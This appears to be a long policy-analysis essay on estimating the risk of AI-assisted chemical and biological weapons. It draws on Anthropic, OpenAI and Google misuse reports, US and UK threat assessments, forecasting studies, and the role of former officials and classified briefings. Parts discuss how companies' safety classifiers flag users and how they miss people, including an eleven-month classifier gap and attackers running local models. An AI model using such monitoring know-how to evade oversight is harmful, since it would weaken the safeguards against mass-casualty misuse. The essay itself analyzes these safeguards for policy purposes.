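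The Yemen case shows what an actor still needs, which public reports on state weapons programs usually leave out. People ask for help with things they can't do, or can't do fast enough. The cell already had hardware and the expertise to use it, and it turned to Claude for programming. Anthropic cautions that it saw only part of the program. The cell had also built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban did not take away what it had gained.

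### What OpenAI and Google have published

Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its services to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes case studies of scams, covert influence campaigns and the targeting of individuals, but none involving a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

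Google's latest account of the misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on November 16. Its findings, described in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), all concern hacking. One AI system studied software updates to see which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed the updates. Google's remedies are similar to Anthropic's. It disables accounts, and SecurityBrief reports that it also feeds what it learns into its models' safety systems.

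OpenAI and Google may have published no biological cases because their investigators found none, or because they found some and told only the authorities. They may also have been looking for other things. For its May edition, the Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which investigates computer break-ins, so it would mostly find hackers. Biologists don't necessarily misuse Claude more than ChatGPT or Gemini, since Anthropic may have looked harder or published more.

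### Can company records supply an attempt rate?

Companies can see projects that historical databases would miss. Probably none of Anthropic's five biology cases would qualify for START's CBRN database. A company can also spot a project at the proposal stage, years before there is any event for a historian to record.

The five cases still don't establish a rate of misuse. By Anthropic's account, none is an established attempt to make a weapon, though by Weber's, several could be part of one. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable, so five is not a total. In a separate check, it examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly figure, because many projects last longer than a month. The check didn't cover lone individuals or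 terrorist groups, who are the main concern of the companies' lower safety thresholds.

A simple count of flagged users would consist mostly of curious people and legitimate scientists. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about dangerous pathogens and ten of them want a weapon. A very good classifier might flag nine of those ten and only one in a thousand of the others. The company would have about 1,009 flagged users, of whom fewer than 1 percent wanted a weapon. Investigators would have to find those nine among students, novelists and vaccine researchers, and the five published cases show how hard that is even with thousands of messages to read.

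Companies also miss people who run open-source models on their own machines. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese researcher who wrote software for attacking air defenses used a privately hosted model alongside Claude. Monitoring can also fail within a company. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also raised its rating of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

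An estimator could try to correct for the people a company misses. If C is the number of confirmed attempts a company sees in a year, then

N = C / (u × s × d)

where u is again the share of attackers who use AI, s is the share of those who use this company's models, and d is the chance that the company detects them. Suppose C is 2. If u is 0.8, s is 0.5 and d is 0.9, N is about 6. If u is 0.5, s is 0.3 and d is 0.5, N is about 27. Criminal cases give a rough idea of u, but outsiders have little basis for choosing s or d. The value of d is also probably lowest for the most skilled attackers, who matter most to the estimate. And if a company confirms no attempts, the formula gives zero however poor its detection is.

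Better statistics would help. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched real cases of AI-assisted hacking to a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. A biological equivalent could give the number of banned accounts by type of user, how many users stated an intention to cause harm, and how many cases the company referred to the authorities. Even without values for s and d, a modeler could check whether those numbers rose faster than the number of users, as long as the company said when it changed its classifiers.

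### Intelligence that governments lack, and the cost to privacy

Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments can't. It cites the toxin researcher, who disclosed information to Claude while asking for help hiding it from the readers of the progress reports. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally learned about weapons projects like the one in Yemen from recovered hardware and public sources, often after someone had used the weapon. Anthropic also says about influence campaigns that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story.

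Chat logs resemble intercepted messages more than satellite photographs, since they can show plans and difficulties as well as buildings. This supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that officials lack the companies' records, though outsiders can't know whether an agency was already watching the Yemen cell. Outsiders can't check the logs either, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". WDBO reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that fall, which gave it a commercial reason to look vigilant. The company says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with other AI companies and government authorities, which may be able to check them against their own information.

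Monitoring users raises a privacy objection because a company has to keep conversations and its staff have to read some of them. Anthropic says safe access to advanced biological abilities will need at least basic data retention. But hospitals, law firms and drug companies have good reasons to want a service that keeps nothing, and a scientist with an unpublished idea might want one too.

Much of the burden of this monitoring falls on innocent people. Most of the 35 research efforts Anthropic found in its 30-day check were ordinary science, and Anthropic does not accuse the scientists in its five published cases of intending harm. It withheld their names because naming them could put them in danger. A government with the same information might be less careful, or might act on a mistaken suspicion.

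Some of the people whose messages reached Anthropic had never signed up for Claude. Anthropic alleges that several Chinese AI companies fed their own customers' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that one batch contained working login details tied to a Russian defense agency. Those details might be valuable to an intelligence service, but the customers had not agreed to let either company use their messages for that purpose.

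John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised another objection, telling the Associated Press that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are making value judgments for all of society without democratic oversight. In the same report, Anthropic criticizes a surveillance platform in Mali that let the security service compile files on phone users without a court order. Anthropic's investigators don't need a court order either, but they have far less power, since they see only what reaches their own product and can close an account but can't arrest anyone. That difference would shrink if agencies relied on companies for messages they would otherwise need a warrant to read.

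Keeping everything from the authorities also has a downside, as OpenAI found after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. But if OpenAI's rule had been strict enough for it to report the attacker's account to the police, the company would probably also have reported many people who never hurt anyone.

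## What have governments published about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction?

Companies pass some of what they find to governments, which also have spies, satellites and weapons laboratories. An official assessment could therefore combine knowledge of the AI models with knowledge of the adversaries, as Hersman and Nelson want. Since 2023 the British and American governments have published several documents that mention AI and mass-casualty weapons. Most do so in a sentence or two, and only one links the subject to a named country.

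### Early warnings about falling barriers

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* came out in 2023 and looked about 18 months ahead. It drew on research, expert opinion, public sources and intelligence assessments. The accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, mentions only one of these sources, the intelligence assessments. Some of the people who wrote the report had presumably seen secret material, but they published none of it.

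They excluded military uses of AI, and therefore state weapons programs, and covered criminals, terrorists, activists and lone actors. They judged that violent non-state actors can use generative AI to gather knowledge for physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. Obstacles such as getting components and equipment and acquiring tacit knowledge would remain, but these had been falling and AI "could accelerate this trend".

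The paper makes firmer but more general judgments that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers for unsophisticated attackers of every kind, and that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks. It includes data on how fast ChatGPT gained users and how much computing power AI systems used, but no comparable data on weapons.

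U.S. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a report on which models might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and released it on June 21, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology. The department found that AI lowers the barrier to entry but that the models of the time had high failure rates, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024).

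Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed the office, said more bluntly in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign actors". "All actors" includes both students and government laboratories.

The department's recommendation on classification may matter more than its judgment of the threat. FedScoop reports that the department asked for "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and these weapons. The request suggests that in 2024 agencies had not agreed on which facts in this area were secret. Without that agreement, it would be hard to write a frank public assessment or brief a company.

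### Three years of threat assessments

The Annual Threat Assessment is the closest thing to a collective public judgment by US intelligence agencies. All 18 contribute to it, so no one else writing publicly on the subject has better access to classified information.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) lists "new chemical weapons" among AI's possible unintended consequences, alongside deepfakes and computer viruses. It names no actor and gives no likelihood. Calling this consequence unintended is odd, because people who design chemical weapons usually do so deliberately. A few lines later, the assessment describes Chinese researchers' enthusiasm for AI in drug discovery, where models predict how a compound will behave in the body, so the agencies may have been thinking of the misuse of similar tools.

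The assessment's paragraph on biological weapons says that advances in "bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, and genomic editing" could enable novel threats, but it doesn't mention AI. Taylor (2024), an editor at the American Institute of Physics, nevertheless read the assessment as expressing concern that new technologies could expand access to weapons of mass destruction.

The agencies also wrote in 2024 that terrorists "will maintain an interest" in attacks with chemical, biological and radioactive materials, and that extremists were circulating instructions "of varied credibility" online. They left this judgment out of the 2026 edition.

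The AI findings that made news in 2025 were about propaganda and hacking. Arab News' *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* reports that U.S. intelligence agencies believed China's military likely planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks. When Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the U.S. Intelligence Community's assessment to senators that March, she mentioned AI once, as one of several industries in which China competes. She also said that even the weakest actors could acquire "asymmetric capabilities" from advanced technologies, but she didn't specify the capabilities or the technologies.

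In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community published a report with a separate chapter on AI, about a page long and mostly about competition with China over models and chips. In a passage about the defense industry, the agencies wrote that AI could "aid in weapons and systems design", but they did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons there. The report's chapter on weapons of mass destruction discusses biotechnology but does not mention AI.

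### The one judgment about a country

The most specific public statement on AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction is in the U.S. State Department's April 2025 compliance report, which says China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence and machine learning" tools to advance efforts related to biological weapons applications. Like the rest of the report, this judgment relies on access to classified information, but the department published no evidence for it.

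The report's statement that Chinese scientists can "probably" use public AI tools for weapons work is weaker than it seems. Anyone with a computer and some training can use these tools, and the intelligence agencies call China the most capable competitor to the United States in AI. A modeler who had never seen the report would already have assigned a probability well above what "probably" implies. The drafters may have doubted whether the tools would advance the work, not whether Chinese scientists could run them, but the sentence doesn't separate the two.

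The Washington Times (2025) also presented the department's judgment about capability as a report of use. It wrote that China "is using artificial intelligence" in suspected bioweapons research, then quoted the department's actual words a few lines later.

The State Department's rules for its report exclude findings that concern only possible future violations, and most of the worry about AI is about the future. In the report, it quotes a 2024 treaty in which Russia and North Korea promise to cooperate in fields that include biology and artificial intelligence. It raises the treaty because of nuclear obligations and draws no conclusion about AI and biological weapons, although it considers both countries to have offensive biological weapons programs.

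### Assessments that rest on tests

Scientists with no special access to secret information wrote the most detailed official publications. For the 2025 edition of the *International AI safety report*, which governments commissioned, 100 experts summarized the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The 2026 edition noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the limits of the companies' tests, and is compatible with either a 2 percent or a 60 percent probability that the models would help.

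The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government and works with its security agencies, reported in December 2025 that leading models gave better advice on laboratory problems than biologists with PhDs. This finding bears on an attacker's chance of success, but the institute did not estimate how many attackers there are.

| Source | Access to secret intelligence | Actors it links to AI and these weapons | Likelihood |
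|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Yes, in part | Violent non-state actors | "Can" and "could" |
| Homeland Security, 2024 | Probably | All actors | None; its head said barriers will fall |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024 | Yes | None named | None |
| U.S. State Department, 2025 | Yes | China | "Probably", for capability |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026 | Yes | None; it makes no link | None |
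| International AI safety report, 2026 | No | Novices | "Could not rule out" |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Probably | None; it tests models | None |

The authors with the best access published the least. A cynic might say that they had nothing to add, but several other explanations fit.

### Why did the agencies keep AI and weapons apart in 2026?

The agencies may not be very worried. They say the assessment focuses on the most direct and serious threats, primarily over the next year, and caution against "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". An AI-designed pathogen might not count as such a threat. The February 2026 trial in which chatbots made no significant difference to novices in a laboratory came out a month before the assessment and may have reassured some analysts. But the assessment isn't strictly limited to the next year, since it also projects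 the number of missiles that could reach the United States in 2035.

Classification is another possible explanation. It could explain why the agencies gave no evidence or names, but not why they left out the topic, which the State Department had mentioned eleven months earlier with the Director of National Intelligence's agreement. The assessment's foreword ends by offering policymakers more "in a classified setting". The agencies also admit that dual-use technologies challenge their ability to detect weapons work, which they might not want to discuss in detail.

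The drafting process probably explains much of the gap. In 2026 the agencies again warned about advances in "bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, and genomic editing", the same four fields in the same order as in 2024. AI changed a great deal in those two years, so the list looks like text carried over from the earlier edition. Different specialists probably wrote the two chapters, and those responsible for AI had been asked, or had chosen, to write about competition with China. Some biologists would also say that "bioinformatics" already covers AI tools, in which case the gap is partly a difference in vocabulary.

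Politics may also have played a part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Trump administration officials had rejected government oversight of unreleased AI tools until the spring, when new models proved able to hack into computer networks. The agencies stopped collecting information for the assessment on March 14, so they wrote it before much of that change. By August, OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to an unnamed person quoted in the newspaper.

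A change of administration might explain why the phrase about new chemical weapons disappeared, but the agencies had already left AI out of their paragraph on biological weapons in 2024, when Biden was president.

Drafting habits seem the best supported of the four explanations, so a modeler shouldn't infer much from the omission. Suppose a modeler starts with a 50 percent probability that the agencies are seriously worried about AI-enabled weapons. If worried agencies would leave the subject out of a public report 50 percent of the time, and unworried ones 90 percent of the time, the omission lowers that probability to about 36 percent. The next assessment will be more informative. If the agencies still omit the subject in 2027, after a year of briefings and Anthropic's published cases, carelessness will be a less convincing explanation.

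### Turning an official word into a number

The State Department's sentence on China is the best candidate for conversion to a probability because it uses a term from the official scale, "probably," which means 55 to 80 percent. The top of that range is only about one and a half times the bottom, so the range looks narrow enough to use.

But a modeler doesn't need to know the probability that China could use AI tools. The calculation needs the probability that China has an offensive program and that the program uses them. The department doesn't say whether China has a program today, so the modeler has to supply a figure. Suppose it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and that a capable program would use AI with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. These inputs are hypothetical. The results are

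lowest: 0.55 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.055

highest: 0.80 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.43

The range now runs from about 5 to 43 percent, and most of that width comes from the two questions the department didn't answer.

The estimate also depends on the size of the effect. In the earlier illustration of a state that might attack, AI added 500 expected deaths a year if the state already had a working weapon and 4,500 if its program had barely started. Multiplying these figures by the probabilities above gives anything from about 30 to about 1,900 expected deaths a year, a factor of roughly 70. The official word "probably" accounts for a factor of only about one and a half, and the rest comes from the modeler's own guesses and the size of the effect, so replacing "probably" with "almost certainly" would hardly narrow the range.

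The newspaper's misreading would also raise the estimate. A modeler who believed that China "is using" AI for suspected weapons research would set all three probabilities at or near 1 and get an estimate somewhere between 500 and 4,500.

The UK paper's judgments use a different scale, printed in the paper, on which "almost certain" means 95 to 100 percent and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent. The American scale has no "highly unlikely", and its nearest term, "very unlikely", means 5 to 20 percent. But LaLonde and colleagues, in their study for the American intelligence office, called it "highly unlikely" that AI would give an unskilled person dramatic capabilities. The low end of their estimate is therefore 10 percent on the British scale, but 5 percent if the phrase is read as "very unlikely" on the American one.

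A British assessment judged that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into private AI companies' progress, which means a probability of 80 to 90 percent on its scale. The forecast is about governments, not attackers, but it supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that officials don't fully understand the models.

### Why "AI could lower barriers" yields no number

"Could" isn't on either scale. It means only that the probability is above zero, so a modeler can assign it almost any value. The British paper is more specific, saying that AI would "almost certainly" lower barriers for unsophisticated attackers, but a modeler still can't use that estimate in a calculation because it doesn't include how far the barriers would fall.

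The small groups in the earlier illustration made one serious attempt every five years, with a 1 percent chance of success, and would have killed 10,000 people if they succeeded. AI would lower a barrier whether it raised that chance to 1.1 percent or to 50 percent, but the first increase would add 2 expected deaths a year and the second would add 980. Someone who is 95 percent sure that AI will lower barriers could expect either increase.

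The claim that AI lowers barriers to these weapons also leaves unclear which barrier is meant, and lowering an easy one achieves little while a hard one remains. The British paper seems to recognize this, since it pairs falling barriers with supply chains that would remain an impediment. But "impediment" is as imprecise as "lower". It could mean a week's delay or an obstacle that stops 99 groups in 100.

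An agency could write a usable estimate without revealing much, such as "It is likely that the AI models of 2027 would at least double the chance of success for a small group with basic laboratory training. We have low confidence in this judgment." With the numbers above, doubling the chance of success adds 20 expected deaths a year. A 55 to 80 percent chance of at least that increase adds a minimum of 11 to 16 expected deaths a year, provided that AI never makes a group's chances worse. The modeler would still have to get the number of groups elsewhere, but would no longer have to guess what "lower" meant.

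Such a sentence would not expose an informant or describe a weapon. But it would let outsiders check later whether the agencies had been right, and analysts who remember the 2002 estimate on Iraq may be reluctant to allow that.

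## Can forecasters and former officials stand in for classified access?

Forecasters outside government publish estimates that outsiders can check, each with a number, a date and a defined event. Retired officials have experience of how weapons programs and intelligence agencies work. An AI company without access to classified intelligence can consult both. The best-known argument for relying on forecasters is that they once outperformed people who had that access.

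### The 30 percent claim

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to forecast world events. It chose five teams from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, written by some of the researchers who took part. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. They recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them, put them in teams and named the top 2 percent each year "superforecasters".

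In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret data. By April 2014 The Washington Times had repeated the figure, citing NPR. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a narrower claim from Tetlock, that the project beat "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25 or 30 percent.

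In a prediction market, people trade options that pay out if an event happens. If an option that pays $1 for a North Korean nuclear test sells for 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60 percent. The agencies' market ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020 and used points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

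*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review that a small research consultancy posted on an online forum, makes the 30 percent claim look weaker. In the comments, Christian Ruhl, who has written about government forecasting, says that somebody leaked the tournament results to Ignatius and that the agencies never denied them. People usually cite a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues as evidence, but it uses data from August 2013 to May 2014, so it can't have been the source for Ignatius's November 2013 column.

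Goldstein's team compared Brier scores, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. The agencies' market averaged 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method averaged 0.15, about 35 percent lower. This means the project's average penalty was smaller, not that its volunteers were right 35 percent more often.

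Most of the people behind the 0.15 score were ordinary volunteers. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that Goldstein's team had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The score also came from the best of about twenty formulas for combining forecasts. That formula gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 percent. Volunteers trading on their own prediction market did about as well as the analysts did on theirs, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from the formula, which might have improved the analysts' forecasts too.

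The analysts on the market were not necessarily experts on what they were forecasting. Ruhl points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the ruble as a break from work.

Samotin and colleagues also note that the agencies' market proved more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. For that comparison, researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and turn their wording into probabilities. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports' by 42. But when two or more analysts read the same passage, their numbers differed by 50 points or more about a quarter of the time. Technicalities and colleagues relate that a critic then found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the analysts' own forecasts and the accuracy of the probabilities they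 drew from the reports, so the comparison may have measured the analysts' forecasting skill more than the reports' accuracy. It also can't show how much secret information improves forecasts, because both the traders and the report writers had security clearances.

The comparisons suggest that a crowd of amateurs, when their forecasts are combined well, can predict public events over the next few months at least as well as a market of analysts with classified access. The agencies made little use of the market, though. One of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that agencies cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. Sixty percent of the interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, and 56 percent said that analysts or policymakers had little interest in numerical probabilities.

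Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies don't systematically score their own estimates. Researchers who scored 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit in Canada found them accurate and well calibrated, meaning that events the unit called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. An agency can evidently score its forecasts, but nobody has published a similar record for forecasts about hidden weapons.

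### Questions that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments need questions with a deadline and an answer that becomes public. Whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon by June meets both requirements, but whether it holds a stock of a particular agent may never become public. A forecaster who said in 1975 that the Soviet Union had no large biological weapons program would have looked right until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in that program, defected.

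Frequent scoring is also how anybody knows who the good forecasters are. It lets forecasters see their mistakes and helps the people combining the forecasts decide whom to trust. Skill at judging elections and ceasefires may carry over to secret laboratories, but there is no record that could show it does. Forecasters on public events can also update their forecasts every week, while there may be only one new satellite photograph of a secret program a year. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, admits that its forecasts don't add much when there is little public information, as when governments decide on the basis of classified data, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*.

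Attacks that would become public present a different difficulty, because they are so rare. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a large man-made epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. The chance of ten years without one is

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 for the first forecaster

(1 − 0.015)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 for the second

A decade without an epidemic would therefore favor the first forecaster by only 1.13 to 1. Even fifty years without one would favor that forecaster by less than two to one, although the second expects five times as many epidemics.

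Loose wording can make a forecast hard to score even when it has a deadline. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine in a series of bombings in 2007. The predicted attack happened if those bombings count, but not if the experts meant an attack that killed thousands.

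### A panel on AI and epidemics

Forecasters have nevertheless tried to quantify the risk of AI misuse. The largest effort, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. Righetti used this survey for his figures on laboratory skill. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

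The researchers asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that estimate would change in 13 scenarios where AI had reached a particular ability, and again if governments and companies had adopted safeguards.

| Scenario | Median specialist's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
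| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but companies protect models against misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most people in the two groups expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but the researchers found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

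Taken literally, the panel's answers implied that the risk was now closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3. After o3 had passed the test, the institute surveyed a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the new panel's median was again 0.3 percent. The two questions differed slightly, since the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Some of the new panel may not have known about the test, or may have thought that AI companies' new safeguards made up for it. But the first panel may also have treated the test as a sign of dramatic general AI progress, while the second could see that a model had passed it without much else happening. Estimators should be wary of using a conditional forecast as the actual risk once the condition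 is met.

The follow-up also asked the panel to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which was still under way, so this forecast could be scored.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help, but it didn't. The virologists knew the most about the work, yet their forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who can do something well forget how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so their larger error could partly be chance. After seeing the result, 65 of the 77 panelists answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

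The panelists behind these medians disagreed widely. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent a year, a factor of 200. The range narrowed afterward, but the panelists had also seen each other's answers, so some of the narrowing may have come from people moving toward the group.

One of the panel's answers gives a hint of what it assumed about attackers. The researchers asked it to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, which is much less than fivefold. Suppose that a share f of the risk comes from novices like those in the trial, and that only their share grows. Then

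1 − f + 5f = 0.7 / 0.3, so f ≈ 0.33

On this reading, about a third of the risk comes from novices and the rest from skilled people, states and laboratory accidents, which the question also covered. The panelists probably didn't do this calculation, but anyone answering has to assume some mixture of attackers, and forecasters have no better information about that mixture than other readers of the public record.

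The surveys were also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti's central estimate for lone attackers without AI was 0.15 percent a year, his reviewers' median was 0.1 percent, and the institute's figure was 0.3 percent. But the reviewers gave their estimates after reading his draft, which included his own numbers, and he had drawn on the institute's survey. The institute also picked his five superforecasters from among those who had given good answers in that survey.

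### What former officials can and can't pass on

One of Righetti's reviewers was Rocco Casagrande, who inspected Iraqi sites for the United Nations before the 2003 invasion and later founded the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. He is now at Deloitte, which Anthropic consulted for its February 2026 risk report. AI companies have also recruited former senior officials. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council, formed in 2025, included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

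The term "national security adviser" covers people who know different things. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, can explain how an agency handles sources and new technology, but a company with a question about fermentation equipment would do better to ask Casagrande.

The most useful thing former officials can lawfully share is judgment. Andrew Weber toured the Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1990s, and someone who has walked through such a plant has a sense of how many people, how much money and how many years it takes to build one. A modeler who has only read about weapons programs could easily be off by a factor of ten. Former officials can also tell a modeler which questions to ask and how to interpret official statements, such as the 2026 judgment that lumps China's chemical and biological capabilities together.

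Former officials can't pass on the secrets themselves. Before American officials see classified information, they sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose it. Those who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit manuscripts on related subjects to the government for review before showing them to anyone without a clearance. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government collect Frank Snepp's earnings from a book about the CIA in Vietnam because he had skipped the review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no secrets.

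The law also restricts how former officials can correct a modeler's figures. If a modeler guesses that a government's program has 200 staff, and a former official who has read the secret estimate says this is much too low, the official has revealed part of the estimate without mentioning a number. Such corrections would be the most valuable help a former official could give, but also the riskiest. A careful adviser will stick to what the public record supports, which the modeler may already have read.

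Their knowledge also goes out of date. Weber left the Pentagon in 2014, years before the new buildings went up at Sergiev Posad. His understanding of how a weapons program works is probably still sound, but his statement that Russia, China and North Korea have such programs today needs newer evidence, unless he has kept a clearance.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an adviser's opinion comes from a secret report, an old rumor or the newspaper. They may also give it too much weight. Ruhl cites experiments on the "secrecy heuristic", in which people rated information as better when they believed it was secret. The same bias makes "If you had seen what I've seen" persuasive, even though outsiders can't check the claim.

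A career spent on threats may also select for people who take them seriously, since those who decide the danger is small have reason to leave the field. Journalists are then more likely to call the ones with alarming things to say. The evidence for this kind of bias is mixed. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament on existential risk generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than biosecurity specialists did. But the two groups gave similar answers in the 2025 survey, and among Righetti's reviewers the superforecasters thought attempts were more common than he did. Former officials can also reasonably point out that American agencies badly underestimated the Soviet program, so a worried official in 1985 would have been closer to the truth than a calm one.

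Ruhl suggests that forecasting platforms are most useful for finding out which experts to trust. A company could test its own advisers by asking each for probabilities on 50 public questions related to their work, such as whether inspectors will get access to a site or whether a government will be accused of using a chemical weapon. After a year it would know which advisers were overconfident. It still wouldn't know whether they were right about secret programs, but it would have better evidence of their judgment than their former job titles.

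### Which substitute suits which attacker?

For lone individuals, forecasters are probably the better choice, because there are millions of people to average over, crime statistics give a starting point, and trials can test the assumptions about skill. Former officials are useful mainly where the public record may undercount. Some of Righetti's specialists suspected a thirtyfold undercount for ricin. If the same were true of viruses, the correction would be far larger than the gap between specialists and superforecasters in any of these surveys.

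Organized groups are harder for both forecasters and former officials to assess. Only three are known to have sought mass deaths with a biological weapon since 1970, so a forecaster's base rate comes from very few cases. A former counterterrorism official may have known one of those groups well, but knowledge of al-Qaeda in 2001 is a poor guide to its branches today. The official's understanding of how such groups look for a scientist, and why they usually fail to find one, stays useful longer.

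Forecasters have hardly any record of expert-backed teams to start from, so the practical experience of inspectors and weapons scientists matters most. A forecaster estimating what 20 trained people could do in six months with a private laboratory would first have to ask somebody like Casagrande.

Forecasters and former officials are weakest as substitutes for classified access when the question is about state weapons programs. Forecasters can estimate whether North Korea is likely to test a nuclear weapon next year, or whether the State Department's next report will accuse China of having an offensive biological program. Reading the report will settle the second question, but China could have such a program whether or not the report accuses it. Former officials can describe what states did in the past. But how much AI would help a program depends heavily on how far along the program is today.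 Forecasters don't know that, most former officials no longer know, and any who do can't legally disclose it.

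## How can secret intelligence reach the people who make the estimates?

A former official who knows how far a foreign weapons program has progressed can't legally tell an AI company, but the government that holds the secret can choose to. It could let company staff read the intelligence, or analyze the intelligence on its own and share only a result.

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Who can check it |
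|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | Classified briefings | A changed decision or figure, without the reason | People with the same clearance |
| Tests inside government | The company's model and secret questions | A verdict | The testing agency and cleared reviewers |
| Declassified summary | Secret reports | A judgment without its source | Anyone, but only against public evidence |
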